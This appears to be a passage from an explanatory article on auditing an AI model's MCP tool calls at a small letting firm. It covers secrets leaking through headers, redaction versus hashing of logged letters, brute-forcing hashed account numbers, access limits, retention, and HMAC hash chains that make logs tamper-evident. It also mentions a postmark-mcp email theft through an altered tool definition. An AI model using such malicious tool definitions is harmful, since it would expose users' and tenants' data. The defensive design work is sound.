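Any gateway or load balancer that decrypts the request might save these lines in a routine log, even if it never stores message bodies. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that a developer could accidentally expose keys or personal information this way.

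The Agentic AI Foundation considers the option underrated, and it is useful and harmless for something like a database region. But the server's developer chooses what to mark, and a client that follows the specification must copy whatever is marked. The client must reject a badly formed mark but is not required to reject a mark on a password.

Encoding a header value doesn't keep it confidential, as the Model Context Protocol proposal points out. Headers can only contain basic characters, so the client converts the name "Zoë" to `=?base64?Wm/Dqw==?=`, which anyone can convert back.

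The host can look for these marks when the firm reviews a server's tools. They are part of the input format, so if the vendor adds one later, the tool definition's hash changes. File names can be exposed even without a mark, because Model Context Protocol requires a client reading a file that a server offers as a resource to put the file's address in the `Mcp-Name` header. A name such as `eviction-notice-zoe.pdf` reveals a good deal by itself.

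### Four ways to record one email

The firm can limit what its own record exposes by saving less. Suppose the assistant drafts a renewal letter to Zoë, a tenant, and wrongly includes her bank account number.

| Record | What the firm saves | What an investigator can establish | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full content | The address and the whole letter | Exactly what the vendor received | Everything in the letter |
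| Redacted content | The letter, with labels in place of the address and account number | That a bank account number went to the vendor, and where it appeared | Anything the redaction missed, such as a remark about rent arrears |
| Hashes | One hash of the address and one of the letter | Whether a letter the firm still has is the one it sent | Any value the thief can guess |
| Metadata only | Time, user, server, tool, size and outcome | That the assistant saved a draft for the manager at 10:42 | When the manager works and which services the firm uses |

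Redaction has to happen before the host saves the entry, because hiding a value only on the screen leaves it in the file. Redaction can also remove evidence. In the `postmark-mcp` theft, a useful check was to compare the recipients in the tool call with those in the email service's log, which is hard if the firm has replaced every address with a label. The firm might therefore keep addresses and redact only the text of its letters.

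A thief can recover a hashed value by hashing every likely value and looking for a match, even though nobody can run the calculation backwards. A UK bank account number normally has eight digits, which gives 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary laptop can try them all within minutes.

The thief may be able to guess even a whole letter from its hash. If the thief has the firm's standard letter and a list of 40 tenants, and the rent is a whole number of pounds up to 5,000, there are only 200,000 possible letters to test. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this, provided the firm stores the key away from the record, because anyone who has the key can still test guesses.

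None of the four options is best for every purpose. The NSA's advice to log exact parameters makes sense for an investigation, and the firm could not have found the account number in call 38 from metadata. But the firm has little reason to keep full letters for as long as it keeps call times, so it can store the two separately and delete the letters sooner.

### Who can read, change and delete the record

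Fewer people should have access to the full content than to the metadata. The firm's programmer may need to know that calls are failing, but not what the letters say. The storage system should also record who opens the content, since a curious employee can misuse it without changing anything.

Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or backup if the key is stored elsewhere. It does little against an attacker who has taken over a running program that can decrypt the data. LiteLLM illustrates the risk of storing the key alongside the data.

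How long the firm should keep content depends on how late problems come to light. A tenant might complain in June about an email from March, so the firm needs to keep at least four months of content. It could keep full content for six months and metadata for two years, then adjust those periods based on how often anyone uses the older entries. Deletion has to cover backups and exported copies too.

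The record also needs protection from the people and programs it describes. The host's log is on the manager's computer, where the manager and any local server running without a sandbox can edit it. The host should send each entry straight to separate storage, using a credential that can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Someone who does not run the assistant should administer that storage. If the company has a gateway, its administrators should not control the only copy. Obsidian advises treating gateway administrators as having full access to the machine the gateway runs on.

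The letting firm has only eight people, so it may struggle to separate these roles completely. The email provider's own log is a useful check because employees usually cannot edit it.

A hash chain can reveal changes that these limits fail to prevent. For each entry, the host makes two calculations:

```text
c = HMAC(r, content)
h = SHA-256(previous h, metadata, c)
```

HMAC is a standard way to compute a hash with a secret key. Here the key is `r`, a new random number that the host stores with the content. Each entry's `h` depends on the entry before it, so changing entry 22 changes `h` for that entry and every later one. Someone who controls the whole file could recalculate the chain, so the firm should send the latest `h` to an outsider, such as its accountant, every evening. If anyone later alters an entry made before that value was sent, the recalculated chain will no longer match it.

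This design also lets the firm delete the letter and `r` after six months while keeping `c`. The chain still works, and without `r` nobody can test guesses about the letter. However, the chain cannot show that an entry was true when the host wrote it, and it doesn't protect entries made since the last value went to the accountant.

### Does inspection become surveillance?

An employee could reasonably object to all this recording. A central log lets an employer search what each person asked an assistant, which might include a question about a medical appointment or a draft complaint about the manager. The employer could also reuse the data for other purposes. For example, the time between a prompt and a click helped the colleague judge the approval of call 22, but an employer could also use it in a performance review. Tenants appear in the log too, though they never chose to use the assistant.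 If someone steals the log, both employees and tenants lose their privacy.

Users also need a record, and it does not have to be stored centrally. A log on the manager's own computer can show that the assistant did something the manager never requested, which matters if a tenant or an employer blames the manager for it. Without that log, the main evidence might come from the vendor whose server caused the problem.

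Local records can make incidents harder to investigate, though. After call 38, the firm searched its other employees' records for the changed tool definition, which it could not have done if each person had kept a private log. People can also edit or lose their own logs.

The hash chain lets the firm store the metadata, the tool-definition hashes and `c` centrally, while the content and `r` stay on each employee's computer. The firm can then find every call that used a suspicious definition, but can't read anyone's letters from the central record. If the firm needs the content to investigate an incident, the employee provides it, and the firm uses `c` to check whether anyone has altered it. An employee could still delete the content, but the firm could tell from the central entry that it was missing.

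Data-protection law in the UK and the EU is another reason to limit recording. Employers may monitor work if they have a lawful reason, but they must normally tell staff what they collect and why, and may not collect or keep more than that purpose requires. They must also complete a written assessment before any high-risk monitoring. Employees' consent rarely gives them a lawful reason, because European regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer. Tenants can also ask for a copy of the information the firm holds about them, and answering these requests takes more work if every letter is in a log as well as in the mailbox.

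The objection is therefore strong against storing everyone's full conversations in one place by default, but much weaker against collecting metadata centrally and opening the content only for a particular incident. The letting firm can work that way and should tell its staff who may ask for the content and on what grounds. A larger company's gateway may have to read every message to decide which to block, but it can discard the content of the calls it lets through.
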